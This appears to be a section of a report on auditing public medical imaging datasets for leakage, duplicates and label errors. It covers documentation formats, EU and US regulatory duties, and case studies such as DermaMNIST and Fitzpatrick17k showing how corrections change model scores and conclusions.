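Before testing, users should name the groups that might get worse results or suffer harm from the technology. They should consult research, medical experts and people with relevant experience, then report performance for each group with its uncertainty. In the invented dataset above, the test set has 12 people over 80 with the disease. If a model detects nine of them, its sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 91%.

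Users should also look for poor performance in groups they did not name in advance. If they check enough groups, some will look bad by chance, so they should keep these results separate from the planned comparisons and try to confirm them on new data.

Finally, users must report the clinical risks created by any gap or uncertainty, and plan how to reduce them. For the patients over 80, the plan might be not to use the model on them until a hospital has tested it on a few hundred more patients in that age group.

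Alderman and colleagues recognise that small teams may not have the time or money to meet every recommendation. They ask teams to explain which ones they did not meet, and they regard an openly documented limitation as a strength. This helps because curators who expect to be punished for admitting faults have a good reason not to look for them.

### Records that a program can read

People can read datasheets, but programs can't easily search thousands of them. Machine-readable formats store the information in fixed fields.

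Croissant is the most general of these. MLCommons, an industry and academic group, released it in 2024. It builds on the vocabulary that websites use to describe datasets to search engines. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files with their checksums and describes how to combine them into records, for instance by linking each image to a row in a table. It can also describe the training and test sets. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for how the data was collected and labelled, its known biases and limitations, and maintenance plans.

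Kaggle and Hugging Face can produce Croissant files automatically. These files make datasets easier to find and load, but they contain only what the uploader provided, so a copied dataset with no known source can still have a valid Croissant file.

MAP, short for Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance, has a narrower purpose. The German team behind *Dataset Collections* designed it after finding more than 100,000 duplicate pairs in public 3D scans. It has two levels:

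- **For the whole collection:** its identifier, the datasets it contains, any overlaps that the makers looked for, and how they handled duplicates.
- **For each source dataset:** its identity, licence and citation, whether the collection uses all or part of it, which older datasets it came from, and any important changes to the images.

Suppose a team wants to train a model on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and test it on the liver scans in LiTS. AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes AbdomenCT-1K, which includes LiTS. If both collections had MAP files, a program could follow these links and warn the team that its test scans may also be in the training data. Today, someone has to find the connection by reading papers or comparing images.

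When scans in two datasets match, a MAP file can also record whether one dataset copied the other or both took the scan from an older release.

| | Datasheet | Croissant | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Written answers | Structured file | Structured file |
| Most useful for | Explaining why and how people made a dataset | Finding, checking and loading its files | Tracing datasets that contain one another |
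| Weakness | Hard for a program to compare | Can omit most of the dataset's history | Says little about patients or labels |

MAP is small so that people will be more likely to complete it, and anyone can fill it in for an older collection. The German team offers a web form that exports the result as a JSON file. But the format is new, and it will help most once many datasets use it, because one missing file can break the chain. A team can use the formats together by writing a datasheet, attaching the table of audit results, and listing the checksums and source datasets in structured files.

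### Binding duties on device makers

The strictest requirements apply to companies that sell medical devices. Under the EU AI Act, software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessment body, or a safety component of such a device. This covers most software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, to manage the training, validation and test data properly. The provider has to consider where the data came from, how it was collected, labelled and cleaned, what biases it might contain, and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also suit the places and people the system is intended for.

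Annex IV of the Act, which lists the required technical documents, mentions datasheets that describe the training data, its origin and its main characteristics. The audit record described above would supply much of this, although no single form of datasheet guarantees compliance. Given the phrase "as far as possible", a few known duplicates need not rule out a dataset, but a company that never looked for duplicates would struggle to show that it had tried to find errors.

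The start date for these rules is less settled than their content. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they start to apply to AI in medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices. Manufacturers should check the text in force rather than rely on the 2027 date.

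Device makers in the EU also have duties outside the AI Act. *Dataset Collections* notes that the Medical Device Regulation already emphasises documenting the data used to verify and validate a device.

These duties don't normally apply to a university team that trains a model only for research, because the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for that purpose. But they matter if a company later turns the model into a product, because the company would need to know where the training data came from. If the researchers used an anonymous copy from Kaggle, that may be impossible to find out years later.

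### Duties on people who publish datasets

Article 10 does not require a hospital to write a datasheet when it posts images online. The hospital's binding duties mostly concern privacy and permission. It has to follow its country's data protection law and usually needs approval from an ethics committee. But Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not limit how people use data once identifying details are removed.

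The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law, is the main exception because it requires organisations that hold data to document it. It will let researchers request health data through official access bodies. Datasets offered this way can carry a quality and utility label, which is compulsory if the organisation collected or processed the data with public funding.

The label covers documentation, technical quality, the patients and period included, and any merging with other datasets. Technical quality includes completeness, accuracy and uniqueness, so repeated records are relevant. The rules apply to most kinds of data from March 2029. The label won't solve the problem of unofficial copies, because a dataset that someone uploads to a public website does not pass through an access body.

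### Guidance and journal checklists

American guidance has less legal force than the EU's rules. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends that companies explain where their training and test data came from, how they determined the correct answers, how well the data represents the intended patients, and how they kept the training and test data separate. The guidance would not bind companies even if finalized, but they need the FDA's permission to sell most such devices, so leaving out this information could delay a decision.

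The principles that the American, British and Canadian regulators published together in 2021 are also advice. One of them is that training and test sets should be independent, and the regulators list patients, sites and the way data was acquired as possible links between the two. The patient and acquisition checks in an audit look for nearly the same links.

Researchers face the most immediate pressure from journals. The CLAIM checklist for medical imaging and the TRIPOD+AI checklist for prediction models both call for reporting the sources of the data, how patients were selected, how missing data were handled and where the reference labels came from. CLAIM also has an item on the level at which the training and test sets are separate, such as image, patient or hospital, so it is not enough to write only "we used a random 80/20 split".

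Neither checklist is legally required, but a journal can make a completed one a condition of submission. Conferences can set conditions too, and in 2025 the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file with each new dataset.

| Requirement | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk devices | Binding from the date in the current text |
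| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Binding now |
| European Health Data Space label | Holders of publicly funded data offered through access bodies | Binding from 2029 for most data |
| FDA draft guidance | Device makers | Advice |
| Joint principles of 2021 | Device makers | Advice |
| CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI | Authors of studies | Advice, unless a journal requires them |
| STANDING Together | Dataset makers and users | Advice, unless a funder or regulator adopts it |

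Like datasheets, the checklists can be completed without testing anything. A statement that the sets are separate at the patient level satisfies CLAIM even if the patient numbers are wrong. Editors and reviewers can reduce this risk by asking for evidence, such as the number of patients in both sets and the method used to search for duplicates.

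## How often audits change results

An audit can reveal a fault in a dataset. Correcting the fault can change a model's score, change the ranking of competing models, or overturn a conclusion, such as the claim that a model detects a disease.

An audit can change the models' scores, their ranking or the conclusion drawn from them, and these need not change together. Suppose three models score 90%, 88% and 85% on a test set that contains copies of training images. If they score 84%, 82% and 79% after the team removes the copies, every score has fallen but the ranking is the same. If they score 81%, 82% and 79%, the ranking has changed too. If all three do no better than guessing, nobody can claim that they recognise the disease. A conclusion can also fail while the scores stay the same, for example when an auditor discovers that file sizes alone predict the label.

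Researchers have counted faults in several groups of published papers, but no representative estimate exists for public medical image datasets. For the other three kinds of change, medical imaging seems to have only individual audits and no systematic counts.

### Counts of faults

Kapoor and Narayanan's total of 294 affected papers comes from 22 earlier papers, across 17 scientific fields, that reported errors in the use of machine learning. All 22 described leakage. The researchers call the total a lower bound, not a survey of a coherent sample, because each field has its own words for these errors, which makes a systematic search difficult. They also looked specifically for papers that documented failures, so a field where reviewers had checked 100 papers and found nothing wrong would not have appeared in the total.

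The same researchers keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Almost a quarter of those, 156, come from a single review of legal research. For 21 of the 41 papers, the list doesn't say how many papers the reviewers checked, so the total can't be turned into a rate. It does give both numbers for three sizeable reviews of medical imaging:

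| Review | Papers checked | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |
| COVID-19 imaging, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |

The shares differ partly because the reviewers counted different problems. The neuroimaging figure covers only dependence between training and test data, while the 78% covers five kinds of error, including having no separate test set.

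In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans that appeared between January and October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 62 remained after checks on how well they documented their methods. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

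The preprint by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) covers 61 papers in detail. The reviewers rated 54 of them at high risk of bias in at least one of four areas (the patients, the model's inputs, the diagnosis it was meant to predict, and the analysis). For the other seven, the risk was unclear in at least one area. Sixteen papers used the Guangzhou X-rays of young children as a comparison group. Only 13 reported testing on external data, and one of those used a dataset that included the training data.

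The share of faulty papers in this review is 26% if a fault means using the children's X-rays, 89% if it means a high risk of bias, and 100% if it means any high or unclear risk.

Roberts and colleagues did not retrain or rescore any models, so their review can't show how far the published scores would have fallen. They excluded another 258 papers before assessing bias, mostly because the papers didn't describe their methods well enough to reproduce. The reviewers say this was not a judgement of those models' quality. Their conclusion is better read as a finding that nobody had good enough evidence to use these models, not that every model would have failed. They also note that all the studies based on public datasets had a high or unclear risk of bias, as did all the others.

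### Newer reviews

Recent reviews differ widely on how common leakage is. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier review of Alzheimer's disease research in which more than half of the papers on neural networks and MRI may have had leakage. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible performance reporting. For dental X-rays, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) found that 4 of 16 publications confirmed a patient-level split. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that most of the studies it covered did not explicitly mention a patient-level split.

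By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) rated the risk of leakage as low in 85 of 91 studies published in 2025. The risk was moderate in two studies, unclear in three, and high or possibly unclear in one.

Some of the disagreement is about how to count publications that don't report how they split their data. Of the 12 dental publications that did not confirm a patient-level split, some divided the images wrongly and others may have divided them correctly without saying so.

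The search may also have favoured sound studies. Sulaimanov and colleagues looked for papers containing at least one of several terms such as "external validation", "bias" and "data leakage", and a team that uses these words is probably more careful than average. This may also explain part of the apparent progress since 2020, because 69 of the 91 studies reported external validation. Only nine of the 91 relied on public datasets, while 60 used data from several centres, so the 93% figure is weak evidence about researchers who download their images.

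All these reviewers relied largely on the papers' text. Sulaimanov and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed leakage not evident from the written descriptions. In a study of models that predict civil war, Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in the code and data of four papers. Readers could not have caught any of these errors from the text alone.

Two checks of the same dataset can produce very different labelling error rates. Fitzpatrick17k's creators had two dermatologists assess 504 of its skin photographs and found 3.4% mislabelled. Gröger and colleagues later used medical crowd workers and a different procedure, and found a rate more than six times as high.

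### Why published audits overstate the rate of faults

Researchers are more likely to publish an audit when it finds problems. Vangala and colleagues set out to study how well models trained on one brain-tumour dataset work on another, but turned the project into an audit after discovering that one dataset contained most of the other. Toufah and colleagues, who reported faults in three of six mammography datasets, had also been preparing to compare models. If the first checks had found nothing, both teams would probably have published their planned studies, with at most a sentence about the checks.

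Publishing audits selectively can distort the published rate of faults considerably. Suppose teams audit 200 datasets, 40 of which have a serious fault. They publish 80% of the audits that find a fault and 10% of those that don't. The literature then contains 32 audits of faulty datasets and 16 of sound ones. A reader would conclude that two-thirds of datasets are faulty, although the true share is one in five.

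Auditors also choose datasets that already look suspicious, such as merged collections on Kaggle or datasets with scores that seem too good. Vangala and colleagues warn that their rates are evidence about the brain-tumour datasets they examined, not estimates for public datasets in general. Clean results can get less attention even within one audit. Zhang and colleagues charted patient overlap for four benchmarks built from the same large collection of tumour data, but left three benchmarks from other sources off the chart because they had no overlap.

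Weak methods can instead make the reported share of audited datasets with faults too low. An auditor who compares only checksums will miss resized copies, and one without patient IDs may miss patient overlap. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the effect of selective publication.

The German study of 3D scans comes closest to a systematic count, because its researchers gathered as many public datasets as they could rather than picking suspicious ones. They found that 136 of 253 datasets (54%) overlapped at least partly with another. That percentage doesn't measure how often results are faulty, because overlap does no harm to someone who uses only one of the datasets.

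For a representative estimate, researchers would have to draw a random sample from a list of public datasets, apply fixed tests and thresholds, and publish every result. If 30 of 100 sampled datasets had a fault, the 95% confidence interval would be 22% to 40%, which is precise enough to be useful. The researchers would also have to decide whether to weight each dataset equally or by how many papers use it. If one dataset in ten has a fault, the unweighted rate is 10%, but if nine papers in ten use that dataset, the fault affects 90% of papers.

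### An audit of three skin datasets

In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) audited three skin datasets and published new scores for corrected versions of two.

#### HAM10000 and DermaMNIST

HAM10000 has 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions, covering seven diagnoses. DermaMNIST, part of the MedMNIST collection, contains the same photographs shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and divided into training, validation and test sets.

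The photographs show only 7,470 different lesions. Of these, 1,956 appear in two or more images, taken from different angles or at different magnifications. DermaMNIST's makers split the data by image, so pictures of one lesion could land in different sets. The dataset has no file names, so the auditors had to ask its makers which photograph was in which set. They found 1,006 lesions (13.5%) in more than one set, including 641 in both the training and test sets.

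Abhishek and colleagues report an overlap of 886 images between the training and test sets. This figure can't include every image of the 641 shared lesions, because each lesion has at least one image in each set, for a total of at least 1,282. It may count matching pairs. The change in the test set's size is easier to interpret. The correction removed 778 of the 2,005 test images, or 39%, leaving 1,227.

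Some lesion numbers in HAM10000 were also wrong. The auditors compared embeddings of all the photographs and checked the 1,000 most similar pairs. In 18 pairs, the two images showed the same lesion but had different lesion numbers, and seven of those pairs were split between the training set and another set. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, which suggests few others remain.

To correct the split, the auditors moved the related validation and test images into the training set. They also made a harder version, which uses all 10,015 photographs for training and 1,511 images from a 2018 competition for testing. These are the accuracies of two standard networks:

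| Network and image size | Original split | Corrected split | Competition test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 28 × 28 | 73.5% | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| ResNet-50, 28 × 28 | 73.5% | 83.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-18, 224 × 224 | 75.4% | 84.7% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | 73.1% | 84.7% | 68.2% |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points after the leakage was removed, although removing leakage should lower a score if it changes anything. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the first two columns, because the networks were trained and tested on different images. The corrected training set is 17% larger, and the corrected test set is only part of the original.

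Image quality also changed in the last two rows. For the original 224 × 224 scores, DermaMNIST's makers enlarged the 28 × 28 images, which can't restore lost detail. The auditors instead shrank the full-size photographs. But accuracy rose about as much at 28 × 28, where no images had to be enlarged, so sharper images probably explain little of the increase.

A simple calculation helps to judge the effect of the smaller test set. If a team removes some test images and scores the same model again, then:

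change in accuracy = share removed × (accuracy on the remaining images − accuracy on the removed images)

ResNet-18's accuracy at 28 × 28 rose by 9 percentage points after 39% of the images were removed. If the same model had produced both results, it would have been about 23 percentage points less accurate on the removed images than on the rest, even though it had trained on other pictures of the same lesions. Lesions that doctors photograph repeatedly may well be harder to diagnose, but such a large gap suggests that retraining on more images also contributed to the increase.

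The competition test set doesn't isolate the effect of leakage either. Accuracy on it was 5 to 7 points below the original scores despite the larger training set, but the test images were different and may have been harder. A fair test would keep the test images fixed and train two models on equal numbers of images, including other pictures of the test lesions for only one of them. Li and Oluwadare used this design for brain tumours.

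#### Fitzpatrick17k

Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 photographs from two online atlases of skin disease. Using embeddings, the auditors found 1,425 pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95. A reviewer confirmed 1,402 of these (98.4%) as duplicates, rejected 16 and was unsure about seven. A second reviewer agreed on all but six pairs. Many copies differed in cropping, size or lighting, and some were mirror images. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses.

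The cleaned version has 11,394 images, 31% fewer than the original. When all the copies of a photograph had the same labels, the auditors kept the largest one. When the diagnoses or skin types conflicted, they removed every copy. They also removed pictures that didn't show skin, including plants and animals.

Some of the removed images may not have been copies. The 1,425 most similar pairs contain at most 2,850 images, but the auditors removed 5,183, so they must also have relied on less similar pairs. Another 5,197 pairs had similarities between about 0.90 and 0.95. The two diagnoses differed in 46% of those pairs, compared with 7% of the most similar pairs. Some of the mismatched pairs are probably copies with conflicting labels, but others may be different patients with similar skin.

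The auditors then repeated seven tests by Groh and colleagues, who had created the dataset:

| Test images | Accuracy in the original study | Accuracy on the cleaned data | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that a dermatologist judged clearly diagnostic | 26.7% | 4.7% | −22.1 |
| All images from the smaller atlas | 27.4% | 16.6% | −10.8 |
| All images from the larger atlas | 11.4% | 5.2% | −6.2 |
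| Skin types III to VI | 13.8% | 14.4% | +0.6 |
| A random sample | 20.2% | 24.1% | +3.9 |
| Skin types I, II, V and VI | 13.4% | 17.3% | +3.9 |
| Skin types I to IV | 7.7% | 12.1% | +4.4 |

Accuracy fell in three tests and rose in four. These scores are low partly because there are 114 possible diagnoses.

Several things changed at once here too. Groh and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same images on which they reported its score, which tends to raise the score. Abhishek and colleagues used separate validation and test sets, had fewer training images, and tried 24 combinations of training settings for each test. They attribute the differences to the duplicates and the missing test set in the original study. Both should have inflated the original scores, so neither explains the four increases, which might come from better settings or the removal of contradictory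 labels.

Duplicates could account for the largest fall in accuracy. Cleaning removed 133 of the 348 images in the first test. The original model was right on about 93 of the 348, and the new one on 10 of the remaining 215. A single model would produce both results if it got 83 of the 133 removed images right, which is plausible if it had memorised copies of them. But the new result is odd, because the networks scored 24% on a random sample of the cleaned data and less than 5% on this test, whose images a dermatologist had called clearly diagnostic and which one would expect to be easier. The test may have had a different mix of diagnoses or some other problem.

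### Audits that scored models again

The following table lists audits that published scores before and after a correction. It can't show how often audits change results, because every team in it had a fault to correct and enough data to measure its effect.

| Audit | Fault | Correction | Change in score | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagis and colleagues, Alzheimer's scans | Slices of one person in both sets | Split by person | Accuracy fell from 94–99% to 66–69% | Networks too close to rank reliably |
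| Li and Oluwadare, brain tumours | Slices of one patient in both sets | Split by patient | Balanced accuracy fell by 0.032 to 0.046 | Top two swapped once, but not in repeats |
| Asare, brain tumours | Duplicates and shared patients | Removed the affected test images | Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points | Network with the best validation score came last on another dataset |
| Vangala and colleagues, brain tumours | Duplicates | Removed them from the test set | Balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average | None among nine networks |
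| Badgeley and colleagues, hip X-rays | Scanner and hospital care linked to fracture | Matched the test patients | AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, but another network stayed at 0.99 | No direct comparison |
| Zhang, Griner and colleagues, COVID-19 X-rays | Sources with different sharpness and contrast | Trained on data from the same hospitals | AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.78 on the model's own test set, but rose from about 0.6 to almost 0.8 elsewhere | One network |
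| Abhishek and colleagues, DermaMNIST | Images of one lesion in both sets | Moved them to the training set and retrained | Accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points | No clear change between two networks |
| Abhishek and colleagues, Fitzpatrick17k | Duplicates, conflicting labels and no separate test set | Cleaned the data and retrained | Accuracy fell in three tests and rose in four | No comparison of networks |

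#### When the score falls

Correcting a fault in a dataset lowers a model's score if the fault was helping the model. The score falls most when the real task is hard and the leaked information reveals the answer, as with the Alzheimer's scans in the first row. Ullah and colleagues cite scores inflated by up to 41% in studies of tissue images that had pieces of one person's tissue in both the training and validation data. The inflation in their own study of eyes was far smaller, because a patient's two eyes often have different diagnoses.

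A better model can have a lower test score. The COVID-19 network that scored lower on its own test set did much better on data from elsewhere.

#### When the score stays the same

According to the formula above, removing images has no effect if the model is equally accurate on the removed and remaining images. This can happen because the model did not memorise the copies or because the same shortcut works on both groups. In the brain-tumour data, the two classes still come from different sources after duplicates are removed. Any trace of those sources in the pixels is as useful to the model on the remaining images as on the copies.

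An unchanged score can also be good news. The hip X-ray network's AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching removed much of the link between the scanner and the diagnosis, which is some evidence that the network did not rely on that link. A stable score after removing duplicates provides almost no such evidence, because removing duplicates leaves the link in place.

#### When the score rises

The simplest explanation for a rise in scores is that the removed images were harder than the rest. The balanced accuracy of Vangala and colleagues' small network rose by 0.033 when they removed the duplicates, which made up 29% of the test images. By the same formula, the network had been roughly 11 points less accurate on the duplicates than on the remaining images. The estimate is approximate because balanced accuracy weights the classes equally.

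A score can also rise because the correction adds training images, removes contradictory labels or comes with better training settings. Correcting wrong test labels can raise the score without changing the model, since correct predictions no longer count as errors. Chaudhry and colleagues reduced errors by 34% after correcting labels and continuing training, so that figure combines some of these effects.

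To find out why a score changed, a team has to change one thing at a time. It can first score the old model on the corrected test set, then retrain it on the corrected training set with the same number of images and settings. When a new score is compared with one from an older paper, as in the Fitzpatrick17k table, several things have usually changed at once.

### Changes in ranking

Correcting a fault can lower every model's score without changing their ranking. The ranking changes only if some models benefited from the fault more than others, or if their scores were very close to begin with. Li and Oluwadare's reversal probably happened because the two models were close. With slices of each patient in both sets, ResNet50 was 0.004 ahead of DenseNet121 in the first run and 0.004 behind it in each of two repeats. A team that had trained each network only once might have reported that patient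 overlap changes which network is best.

In the audit by Vangala and colleagues, removing the duplicates did not change the ranking of the nine networks. On the external SARTAJ images, however, ConvNeXt-T fell from first place to seventh, and ResNet-18 rose from eighth to third. Some of this may be noise, because the scores of two other networks had standard deviations above 0.07 across training runs, and SARTAJ has known label errors.

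Changing the labels can also alter how models rank, as Fytas and colleagues found with chest X-rays. These examples suggest that a new dataset or a different kind of label is more likely to change a ranking than removing duplicates is, but there are far too few to show how often either happens.

For many datasets, nobody has checked whether an audit would change the results. *MalariaNet* (2026) describes a popular collection of 27,558 blood-cell images from about 200 patients' slides. Every file name includes the slide number, so splitting the cells by slide is easy, yet researchers usually split them at random. According to the paper, no known earlier work had measured how much this inflates scores or whether it changes which kind of network scores best. The first version of the study also used a random split.

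### Overturned conclusions

Whether a correction overturns a conclusion depends on what the paper claimed. Li and Oluwadare's networks still had a balanced accuracy above 0.92 on new patients, so the claim that they can distinguish three types of brain tumour in this dataset still holds. The networks that Yagis and colleagues trained to detect early Parkinson's disease did no better than guessing on new people, so the results don't support a claim that they can detect it.

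Claims about which method is better are easier to overturn, because a small change in the results may be enough. The clearest example comes from outside medicine, in Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of the papers compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and reported that the complex models were better. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others reused the resulting dataset, and the fourth gave its models inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

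In the brain-tumour data, by contrast, the scores hardly changed. But Vangala and colleagues concluded that the scores were not evidence of tumour recognition, because a classifier that never saw the images did nearly as well. They claim only that this dataset can't show whether the published models recognise tumours.

Some conclusions can be rejected without re-evaluating a model. Journals retracted studies based on data of unknown origin because the evidence was unreliable, and there was no corrected dataset on which to repeat the work.
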